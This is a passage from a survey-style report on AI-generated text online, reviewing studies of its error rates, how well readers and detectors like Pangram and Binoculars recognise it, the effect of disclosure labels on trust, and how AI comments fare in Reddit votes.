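The quickest improvement would be to compare errors on AI pages and other pages directly, which needs no new data. Dolezal and colleagues made this comparison for similarity and tone but do not report one for errors. In the example above, about 175 of their 1,000 claims would come from AI pages, and about nine of those would be false, compared with four of the other 825. A test would detect this difference about nine times in ten, because the AI share varies far more between pages than between months. Clustered errors would lower that figure, but it would still be much better than one in four.

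That comparison would show whether AI pages are worse, but not whether AI is the cause. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same writers or sites over time. The 20,132 articles that Russell and colleagues collected from ten reporters would be suitable, since they run from before ChatGPT to 2025. Fact-checking each reporter's human-written and AI-generated articles on similar subjects would hold the writer, and mostly the newspaper, constant. Comparing the results with those for reporters who never took up AI would then control for changes that affected everyone, such as cuts in editing staff.

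The checkers should not know which articles are AI-generated. Since the writing style of many would reveal this, someone would need to extract the claims and restate them plainly before checking starts. Two people should judge each claim and record separately whether reliable evidence contradicts it and whether the cited source supports it.

A study with about 20 articles in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as 5% against 41%. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 5% against 10%, which would still matter to readers, it would need about 430 in each.

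Repeating the monthly test on the whole web would take more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the example, researchers would need to check about 160 claims a month, roughly five times as many as before. If 5% of claims on ordinary pages were false to begin with, they would need about 670. The original fact-checking took 50 people 41 minutes each, about 34 hours in total, so the smaller of these studies would take around 170 hours of checking. Researchers could also sample pages in proportion to how often people visit them, which would test the complaint most of the public made, about the errors they come across.

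## Whether readers and detectors can recognise undisclosed AI text

Authors and publishers rarely say whether a person wrote a page, so readers usually have to judge from the wording or use detection software. Most people do little better than guessing, though those who often use chatbots for their own writing can be very good at it. The best detectors now make few mistakes on ordinary English prose, but free ones make many more. Even a small error rate produces many false accusations when most posts are human-written.

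### What readers can tell

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. In the seven studies of application statements and academic writing, readers were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramos did not calculate an average for all text because the studies were too different to pool. Individual results ranged from 28%, for instructors trying to spot machine translations into Arabic, to 100%, for two poetry critics.

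Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly better than chance. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the authorship of narrative texts 66% of the time. In the other, people talked to a partner who might be a chatbot, and those who knew this were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. That study had only 21 participants, but it is the closest to ordinary browsing, where people seldom have a reason to ask who wrote a page.

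Ramos's count puts studies with few readers at a disadvantage because it treats each reader as a single observation, however many texts they judged. Two readers can never count as clearly better than chance, since the 95% confidence interval starts at 34% even if both have a perfect score. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme were 97% and 99% accurate, but their result still didn't count as clearly better than chance.

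Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, found little evidence that people could distinguish AI-generated advice on diabetes and back pain from human-written advice. Neither living with the condition nor a short training in recognising AI text seemed to help, so a health forum can't rely on its members to spot AI advice.

Familiarity with chatbots' prose helps much more. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who also worked on the newspaper audit, collected 150 articles from American publications such as the *New York Times*. For each article, they had a language model write one with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing judged the first 60 articles. They identified 57% of the AI-generated articles and mislabelled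 about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used models for writing identified 93% of the AI-generated articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of all 300 articles.

Five people are too few to show how common this skill is. The researchers found one excellent judge in their first group and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The five also varied in skill, and one identified only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, because its contractions and slang seemed human. All the human articles were professionally edited, so the results may not apply to forum posts.

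### Cues that help and cues that mislead

The frequent chatbot users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence patterns in 36%. They looked for words and constructions that models overuse, while the inexperienced readers were suspicious of any unusual word.

| Cue | What readers infer | How reliable it was |
|---|---|---|
| Any elaborate or rare word | AI | Misleading |
| Words that models overuse, such as "testament" | AI | Useful, but some people use them too |
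| Grammatical mistakes | AI | Misleading, since people make more of them |
| Neutral tone | AI | Misleading, and a cause of many false accusations |
| Contractions and slang | Human | Misleading with newer models |
| Quotations that all sound alike | AI | Useful |
| Invented people called Emily or Sarah | AI | Useful, but only one reader noticed |

At least one of those two names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Such habits change with each model, so a reader who learned them in 2024 would have to keep learning new ones. Even good cues lead to some false accusations. When the frequent users mistook human writing for AI text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

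Shulman and colleagues connect the problem to signalling theory, in which a signal is trustworthy when it is hard to fake. Good grammar is no longer hard to fake, since a model can produce it easily.

### How detectors work

Pangram, the detector behind most of the figures in earlier sections, is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Visokay and colleagues used its free open model, which its developers made by further training a small general-purpose language model on human-written texts paired with AI-edited or AI-generated ones. Because the paired texts cover similar ground, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing rather than differences in topic. Given a new text, it estimates how likely each label is.

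Binoculars, a free detector from a different research group, needs no examples of AI text. It measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. If the model gives the *i*-th word a probability *pᵢ*, based on the words before it, then for a text of *n* words

average surprise = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *pᵢ*.

AI-generated text tends to have low surprise, because models mostly choose words that models consider likely. But the topic matters too. A page about a Swedish rabbit breeder contains unexpected words whoever writes it. Binoculars therefore uses a pair of related models and divides the surprise of the actual words by the surprise that one model would register at the other's predictions:

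score = surprise at the actual words / surprise at the predicted words.

The detector Binoculars scores how far a text strays from language models' predictions. People usually stray further than models do, so a low score suggests AI. Binoculars can therefore mistake very predictable human writing for AI text.

With either method, a stricter setting wrongly flags fewer human authors but misses more AI text. In the test by Russell and colleagues, Binoculars caught 73% of o1-pro's articles at the setting meant for the best overall accuracy and 10% at the setting meant to avoid false positives.

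The open Pangram model and Binoculars were about equally good at detecting fully AI-generated English texts, but they differed on pieces that people had written together with a model. Pangram flagged 94% of a collection of these pieces, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

### How often detectors are wrong

Visokay and colleagues set both free detectors, Binoculars and the open Pangram model, to flag 1% of the human text in a test collection. On the real English pages from before 2022, Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% and the open Pangram model 4.5%. These rates varied with length and language.

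| Pages from before 2022 | Wrongly flagged by the open Pangram model | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English, 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| English, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Binoculars does better on longer texts, which give it more words to average. The open Pangram model does worst on the longest pages. Its errors cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger it more than the prose does. Both detectors are weak outside English. The open Pangram model caught 36% of AI-generated texts in other languages, and Binoculars caught 15%.

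Pangram's paid version is much better. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. It also caught 71% of the AI-generated texts in other languages. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites error rates of 0.04% on human text and 0.14% on AI text for Pangram's May 2026 version.

General-purpose chatbots now detect AI text about as well as specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots without web access a text and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The specialised detector Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and wrongly flagged none. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 55% accurate, close to guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate.

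These rates come from favourable conditions, because the researchers had removed all non-English texts and any whose human authorship they doubted. When a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, the leading chatbots recognised this only about 80% of the time. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Several also worked on the newspaper audit or the study of frequent chatbot users, which means that much of the evidence comes from an overlapping group of people.

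Tests on old pages also can't measure how often detectors wrongly flag people writing today, who may have picked up phrases from chatbots. Desai and colleagues tested chatbots on 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. The chatbots flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of these may be false positives and others AI-generated articles that Pangram missed, but nobody can be sure which.

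A detector's reliability also depends on which label it gives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. Both very rarely labelled an essay as AI, but the false-positive rate rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. Pangram's classification of 3.9% of newspaper articles as mixed is therefore less certain than its classification of 5.2% as AI-generated.

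According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists from what the detector is meant to judge. A flag is therefore weak evidence against someone who wrote a post in German and had a model translate it, as LessWrong advises. Rewriting an AI-generated text lowers the chance that a detector will catch it.

### What a flag is worth

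A detector's error rates don't tell a moderator how likely a flagged post is to be AI-generated, because that also depends on how common AI posts are. If a fraction *p* of posts are AI-generated, and a detector catches a fraction *s* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human posts, then

chance that a flagged post is AI-generated = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

If 50 of a forum's 1,000 posts are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human posts will flag 45 AI posts and 9 or 10 human ones, so about 83% of its flags will be correct. A reader who judges both kinds of post correctly 58% of the time will suspect 29 of the AI posts and 399 of the human ones. About 7% of those suspicions will be correct, barely better than the 5% expected from picking posts at random.

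The next table applies the same calculation to error rates from the studies above. The last column uses a share of 50%, roughly Graphite's estimate for new English articles.

| Judge | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 5% of texts are AI | Flags that are right if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who is right 58% of the time | 58% | 42% | 7% | 58% |
| Open Pangram model, English pages | 72.5% | 4.5% | 46% | 94% |
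| Frequent chatbot user | 93% | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Detector in the example | 90% | 1% | 83% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, English test texts | 97% | 0.01% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

On a forum with few AI posts, almost half the accusations that even a skilled reader makes on sight will be wrong. The figures in Gemini's row are also sensitive to its false positive rate. If Gemini wrongly flagged 0.5% of human texts, as it may have done with recent news, 91% of its flags would be right when 5% of texts are AI-written.

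Small error rates add up for people who post often. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written posts and its errors are independent, someone who writes 50 posts has a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Errors probably concentrate on people whose style resembles AI text, so a few would be accused repeatedly and most would never be. Running the same detector on more of their posts would then repeat the mistake.

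A second detector is more useful if it works differently from the first. On 1.77 million old English-language pages, the open Pangram model and Binoculars flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Acting only when both flag a page would cut false positives to 0.3%. It would also cut the share of AI text caught from 72% to 58% on one test collection, and probably by more on real web pages, where Binoculars performs poorly.

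### Who gets wrongly accused

Early detectors were more likely to mistake writing for AI text when the writer was using a second language. Liang and colleagues showed this in 2023 for several popular detectors, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. Non-native writers' wording tends to be more predictable, and detectors associated predictable wording with AI. Turnitin, which sells detection software, later reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. Most forum comments would fall below that length. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* reports that Pangram's May 2026 version has fewer false positives on non-native English than earlier versions, but doesn't give the size of any remaining gap.

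Many autistic writers have reported false accusations, and Chambers and Kelley tested whether detection software contributes to them. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar kinds of post. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of those from the general forums. When the researchers dropped posts shorter than 300 words and cut the rest to that length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. Both differences were statistically significant, but they amount to four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

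Chambers and Kelley used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so their result is weak evidence about current software. They couldn't confirm who was autistic, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-generated. They suspect that the mixture of writers in both groups hid a larger gap. Predictable wording doesn't explain the difference, because posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable. Nobody has repeated the test with a current detector. Its errors may be too rare to matter much, or they may still fall mostly on the same people.

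People also accuse writers of using AI without relying on detection software. Chambers and Kelley describe a professor who was accused of using AI because of their emails, and a university admissions officer whose personal checklist for spotting AI essays closely resembled clinical descriptions of autistic writing. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

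Professional writers are also accused of using AI, as the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was in May 2026. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, was widely mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written it. The accusation came to nothing. Desai and colleagues argue that the method would have worked a few months later, because chatbots have since become good at detecting AI text.

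In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues cited the case, which was still open at the time, as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof of authorship.

Suspicion of AI may be growing, in book reviews as well as on forums. The clearest measurement is for images and video. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge whether items posted by others are real. On 285 posts with a known answer, the community was right 72% of the time. It called 55 of 166 real items AI and missed 24 of 119 AI items. The odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month over the year, though members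 also became somewhat better at catching AI items.

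## What disclosure does to readers' trust

Since most readers can't reliably recognise AI text, many find out that a page is AI-generated only if somebody tells them. In most experiments, telling them makes them trust the writer less. It also makes them slightly less likely to believe a headline, even a true one. It seems to have much less effect on whether an argument persuades them.

### The basic experiment

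Researchers measure the effect by giving everyone the same text and telling a randomly chosen group that AI wrote it. Both groups read identical words, so the quality of the text can't explain a difference between their ratings. Random assignment also makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and opinions about AI. What remains is the disclosure penalty:

disclosure penalty = average rating without the label − average rating with the label.

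Comparing real pages with and without AI labels would mix the labels' effect on trust with differences between the texts. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, therefore varied the author and the label separately. When no headline had a label, readers rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals for the same stories, on a scale from 1 to 6. An AI label lowered the accuracy rating of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points. Comparing only labelled AI headlines with unlabelled human ones would have shown a difference of about 0.02 points, hiding both effects.

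### Whether a label helps readers tell true from false

The 1,976 Americans in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true headlines from mainstream news outlets, and half were false ones taken from fact-checking sites. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how likely they would be to share them.

AI labels lowered the ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. The average drop was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label that said "False". Without labels, readers rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Putting an AI label on both kinds leaves that gap roughly unchanged, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. Putting "False" on the false ones lowered their accuracy rating by 0.58 points, which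 widened the gap to about 1.9.

The design made any other result unlikely, though. ChatGPT's headlines were true as often as the human ones, so the label contained no information about truth. On the web, AI text may be wrong more often. If a label lowers belief by *d* points wherever it appears, it widens the gap between true and false items by

*d* × (share of false items with the label − share of true items with the label).

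Suppose that a site publishes equal numbers of AI-generated and human-written articles and labels all the AI-generated ones. If 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones contain errors, the rates Russell and colleagues found in newspapers, the label would appear on 89% of the faulty articles and 38% of the sound ones. If the label lowers an article's rating by 0.21 points (*d*), the gap in ratings between sound and faulty articles would widen by about 0.11 points, roughly a fifth of the effect of the "False" labels. Where AI text is as accurate as human text, the label would make readers doubt sound articles without helping them identify faulty ones.

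Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false. Someone has to check the content before adding that label, whereas a publisher can add an AI label knowing only how it produced the text.

The experiment also tested two concerns about labels: that readers may take unlabelled items as more reliable once some items have labels, and that labels may reduce trust in news or journalists in general. When the researchers labelled only half of the AI headlines, readers did not rate the unlabelled ones significantly higher, and seeing the labels did not reduce participants' general trust in news or journalists. But readers rated human-written headlines 0.12 to 0.20 points lower when they wrongly had an AI label, depending on the comparison. A site that labels text automatically would therefore lower the ratings of human writers' work whenever its detector mistook that work for AI text.

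### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Altay and Gilardi suspected that readers were reacting to what they imagined AI had done. They ran a second experiment with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, giving some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them labelled headlines.

| Definition that participants read | Change in ratings compared with no label |
|---|---|
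| None | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | None that was significant |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | None that was significant |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

Participants who saw the label without a definition reacted much like those told that AI had done everything. When asked what the label meant, participants agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article. A newspaper that uses AI to tidy a reporter's prose but labels the article only "AI-generated" is therefore penalized for something it didn't do. The penalty is small in either case, about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale.

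### Trust in the person who used AI

Disclosure affects readers' judgements of the writer much more. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI, and disclosure lowered trust in all 13. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona news article that also reports some of the effect sizes. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

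Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had checked the result. Altay and Gilardi's readers, by contrast, stopped minding once they learned that AI had played a small part, but they were judging whether headlines with no named author were true. Proofreading hardly affects whether a claim is true, though it may affect what people think of a writer who needed help with it.

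Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is normal and proper for their role. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they divided legitimacy into three perceptions: typicality (whether people usually work this way), commitment (whether the person is making an effort) and authenticity (whether the work is sincere and the person's own).

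Researchers asked 130 people about an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 76 thought it inappropriate and explained why. Some said it wasn't common practice, while others said she was "taking the easy route" or that it seemed insincere. The researchers didn't question the other 54 further, so the interviews show why people object but not how common objections are.

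They then ran an experiment in which 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter dismissing a colleague. Some participants learned that the managing director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in this group and 2.81 in the group that learned nothing about AI. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of individual answers gives the standardised effect:

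(2.81 − 2.38) / 0.95 ≈ 0.46,

which is conventionally a moderate effect. With so few participants, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87, although a replication found the same pattern. A dismissal letter is also a situation in which people particularly expect a human touch.

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure first strikes people as atypical, which makes them think harder about commitment and authenticity. If so, disclosure should reduce trust less as AI use becomes ordinary. The data fit this order but don't establish it, because the researchers measured all three perceptions at the same time and did not vary them separately.

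### How much AI, and in what kind of text

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the penalty for disclosure grows with the share of a text attributed to AI. The researchers had 261 Japanese readers rate the supposed author of a text, then told them that some percentage of it, from 0% to 100%, was AI-generated or AI-edited. They highlighted those sentences and had the readers rate the author again. A model had written every text, and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random.

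As the disclosed AI share rose, readers rated the author lower on trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Trustworthiness fell nearly twice as steeply as competence. Ratings for trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology because of a disclosed AI share of only 10%. Those three ratings fell less for encyclopedia entries, news reports and instructions, but readers of these texts were the most likely to complain that the author no longer seemed credible or expert.

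The readers' explanations show how a label changes the way people read. In 132 responses, readers complained that the writing was mechanical or unnatural, though they had just rated the same text without knowing about AI, and the highlighted sentences were no more mechanical than the rest. Another 103 responses complained of laziness or lack of effort, 77 of them about texts with a disclosed AI share of at least 50%. But 183 responses described the AI use as appropriate or as making no difference, mostly when the share was below half.

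This before-and-after design probably exaggerates the penalty compared with a label at the top of a page. Readers formed an opinion of the author before learning about the AI, which is closer to catching someone than to being told in advance. Being asked the same questions twice could also make readers think their answers should change. Some readers who learned that the text they had read was 0% AI raised their opinion of the author, so disclosure can also help a writer.

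### Articles, research summaries and arguments

The word "trust" is often used for all the outcomes in these experiments, though they change in different ways. A reader can believe a claim, rate the text highly, trust its author and be persuaded by the text, or do only some of these.

| Outcome | Study | Effect of telling readers about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim | Altay and Gilardi | Headlines lost about 0.2 points on a six-point scale |
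| Rating of the text | Akpinar and colleagues | Ratings of clarity did not fall |
| Trust in the author | Schilke and Reimann | Fell by 0.46 standard deviations |
| Persuasion | Gallegos and colleagues | None that was significant |

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed Americans real articles from HeyWire AI, a company that generates news automatically, with and without a label. Readers found the labelled articles less trustworthy, by about 3.6 percentage points on Altay and Gilardi's conversion, but no less accurate or fair. The label evidently changed their opinion of the publisher more than their opinion of the contents. Most of the loss of trust disappeared when the article also listed its sources, which gave readers another reason to trust a text whose author they doubted.

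Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, reported a trust benefit from disclosure rather than a penalty. They had 69 readers, all with some expertise in machine learning, rate research paper abstracts in three versions: the original, the original edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. One group knew which version they were reading, and the other had to guess. Readers rated their trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

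| Version of the abstract | Trust among readers who had to guess | Trust among readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raises trust even in fully AI-generated abstracts, but their figures support this only for the other two versions. Trust in the AI-generated abstracts barely changed, although the score was statistically distinguishable from zero only with disclosure. With disclosure, these abstracts also went from 0.14 points ahead of the human-written ones to 0.23 behind, which looks like the usual penalty.

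The other gains may partly come from the comparison group, whose readers had to guess who wrote each text. Guessing makes readers suspicious of everything they read, and this group spent much of its effort looking for signs of AI, which ordinary readers of unlabelled pages mostly don't do. Still, when readers who knew the authorship could choose among all three versions, 55% picked the one that a person had written and a model had edited. Disclosed AI assistance did not put these readers off, but all of them had used language models.

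Labels seem to affect persuasion least. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The argument was labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The arguments moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect with the AI label differed by 0.11 points from the effect with no label and by 1.04 points from the effect with the human label, and neither difference was statistically significant. Readers' accuracy judgements and willingness to share the message didn't differ significantly either, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

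The experiment might well have missed a penalty as small as the one for headlines, because the researchers designed it to detect differences of about three points. Its margin of error allows for the AI label to have reduced persuasion by as much as 1.7 points compared with no label, nearly a fifth of the persuasive effect. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, and the word "expert" may have reassured readers. A plain "AI-generated" label on an unchecked page could do more damage.

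*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes experiments by Ji and Zhang on corrections of health misinformation. An "AI-written" label made the messages less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for some of the loss. Readers can assess an argument's reasons for themselves but mostly have to take a headline on trust, which may be why the label mattered for Altay and Gilardi's headlines and not for Gallegos's arguments.

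### Who minds, and in what company

Schilke and Reimann found that the trust penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, and sometimes appreciative. Findings on age are mixed. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, but in a study of news audiences, readers under 35 most often said that a label made them much less likely to trust a story.

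*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, a study by Trusting News, an American organisation that advises journalists, involved ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. They put their own disclosures on real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Among respondents, 42% said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. These readers had chosen to respond, and they were reporting how they thought the disclosure had affected them. Trusting News also worked with Toff on two controlled experiments, in which a broader sample of Americans read stories with or without a disclosure. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents slightly lowered trust in the news organisation. Disclosing that it had drafted or summarised the story produced falls that were not statistically significant, and disclosing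 translation made virtually no difference. These results suggest that disclosing greater use of AI doesn't always reduce trust more.

Among readers who saw an AI disclosure, confidence in the organisation rose slightly as the label added how the newsroom had used AI, that a person had reviewed the result, and why. Confidence was still highest among readers who saw no label or a label saying that no AI was used.

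The penalty may also depend on what surrounds a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research suggesting that people distrust AI-written text mainly when they believe that some of the texts they see are AI-generated and others are not, as is now the case on most of the web. Longoni and colleagues' experiments with 4,034 Americans, described in Boston University's *Do People Believe Generative AI?*, found something similar with headlines. Altay and Gilardi calculate that the penalty for an AI label in those experiments was 1.9 percentage points when readers saw only one kind of label, and 3.6 when they saw both AI and human labels. But in their own study, Altay and Gilardi found about the same penalty whether they labelled all the AI headlines, half of them, or a mixture of AI and human ones.

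### Keeping quiet and being found out

Writers can gain by using AI without saying so, which the comparisons so far leave out. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British volunteers wrote paragraphs of political opinion, then edited an AI version until it reflected their views. Other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, the same writers seemed clearer, more confident and much more informative. They also seemed better educated, richer and 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

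Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they edited the AI paragraphs only 23% of the time and preferred them to their own 63% of the time. Warning them about the distortion changed neither habit. Having software choose among several drafts halved the effect on extremity, but writers liked the chosen drafts less because they also sounded less confident and clear.

The false impression made readers more trusting and easier to persuade. In one test, 802 readers each received 20 pence and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers tripled the gift, and the writer could return some of it, so a larger gift indicated more trust. Writers who had used AI received 1.56 pence more on average, and their paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.41 points more. Both advantages came mainly from the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across.

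Undisclosed AI use therefore raises trust and disclosed use lowers it, which gives writers a strong reason to keep quiet. Being caught is worse than either. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when a third party exposes the use of AI, for instance with a detector. If disclosure costs a writer *D* in trust, exposure costs *X*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, then disclosure is the better choice for a writer who cares only about trust when

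*q* > *D* / *X*.

If exposure reduced readers' trust 1.5 times as much as disclosure did, disclosing would be the better choice only for writers who expected to be caught more than two times in three. Many writers will reasonably expect to be caught less often than that, which may be why almost none of the flagged articles in the newspaper audit carried a disclosure. Schilke and Reimann warn that compulsory disclosure without enforcement would mainly penalise the people who comply.

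### Whether people want to be told

Most people say they want disclosure. In earlier research by Trusting News, 94% wanted journalists to be open about using AI, and nearly as many said it was very important to know whether a person had reviewed the result. In the later survey of newsroom audiences, more than half called disclosure "extremely important" for every use of AI except translation, where 43% did. Machine-learning experts are more divided. Of the 69 in Akpinar and colleagues' study, 39% strongly favoured disclosure, while another 35% were enthusiastic about language models and on average disagreed that authors should always disclose using them.

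Readers may want AI labels so that they can trust the text less or skip it. A large majority of Altay and Gilardi's participants supported labels on AI-generated news, and 62% expected such labels to make them believe headlines less. Toff and Simon cite a Swiss survey in which 29% of people were willing to read news made entirely by AI, compared with 84% for news made without it.

Publishers, by contrast, have an interest in readers not noticing a disclosure, and a label's design can make it easier to miss. In the Trusting News experiments, more than 80% of readers noticed a disclosure at the bottom of an article or beside it. Only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon, and only 26% did so for translated stories. Trusting News suggests that labels readers have to click on might be a "happy medium" because they disclose AI use without attracting unwanted attention,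 but most of the people who say they want to know would then not find out.

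## How AI text fares in votes, ratings and replies

Disclosure experiments predict a penalty for AI text only where readers learn or guess that AI was used. Field studies of forums, shopping sites and social networks, where people choose whether to respond and mostly see no AI label, are broadly consistent with this. AI text that passes unnoticed scores about as well as human text, and sometimes better. Suspected AI use is associated with harsh reviews, though it doesn't seem to lower books' positions on bestseller lists. There is little evidence on how labelled AI text fares outside the laboratory.

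### Unnoticed AI comments on Reddit

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected 38 million comments and 4 million submissions (the posts that open a thread) from 51 popular subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector that, like Binoculars, looks for predictable wording. To avoid false positives, they counted a text as AI-generated only if its estimated probability was 99% or more. They also dropped texts shorter than 250 tokens (about 190 words), which left 9 million comments, roughly a quarter of the total, so the results don't cover short replies.

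AI text was rare by this strict standard. It peaked at 8.5% of longer comments on r/teenagers in February 2023, and at 7.7% on r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% on r/askscience in July 2023. It never passed 1.3% on r/politics, and the forums on suicide and mental health had very little. About 2% of active users posted all of the AI text. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated share.

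The researchers compared comments by score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, and didn't count replies. They analyzed each forum month by month, keeping the 102 forum-months with at least 50 AI and 50 human comments. For each one, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments and tested the AI comments against every sample. In 76 forum-months, most tests showed no significant difference. In the other 26, most tests did, and AI comments scored higher in all but one. If authorship made no difference, chance would produce only about five such forum-months, some favoring AI comments and others favoring human ones.

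| Forum | Months with a consistent difference | Higher scores | Average size (Cliff's δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/relationship_advice | 10 | AI | 0.28 |
| r/teenagers | 7 | AI | 0.20 |
| r/technology | 3 | AI | 0.27 |
| r/politics | 2 | AI | 0.30 |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 1 | AI | 0.17 |
| r/worldnews | 1 | Human | −0.28 |

These rows add up to 24 months, so the published breakdown leaves two of the 26 unexplained. Cliff's δ compares random pairs of comments:

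δ = chance that the AI comment scores higher − chance that the human comment scores higher.

If there were no ties, a δ of 0.28 would mean the AI comment won 64% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because La Cava and colleagues averaged δ only over the samples that showed a significant difference.

The r/teenagers months are also open to some doubt because they begin in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers found the early flagged comments there repetitive and unpunctuated, and attributed them to older text generators, but a detector might also flag jokes that teenagers pasted repeatedly. AI comments were also longer than human ones in every type of forum, averaging 339 words against 265 in advice and support forums, and long comments may earn more votes regardless of who wrote them.

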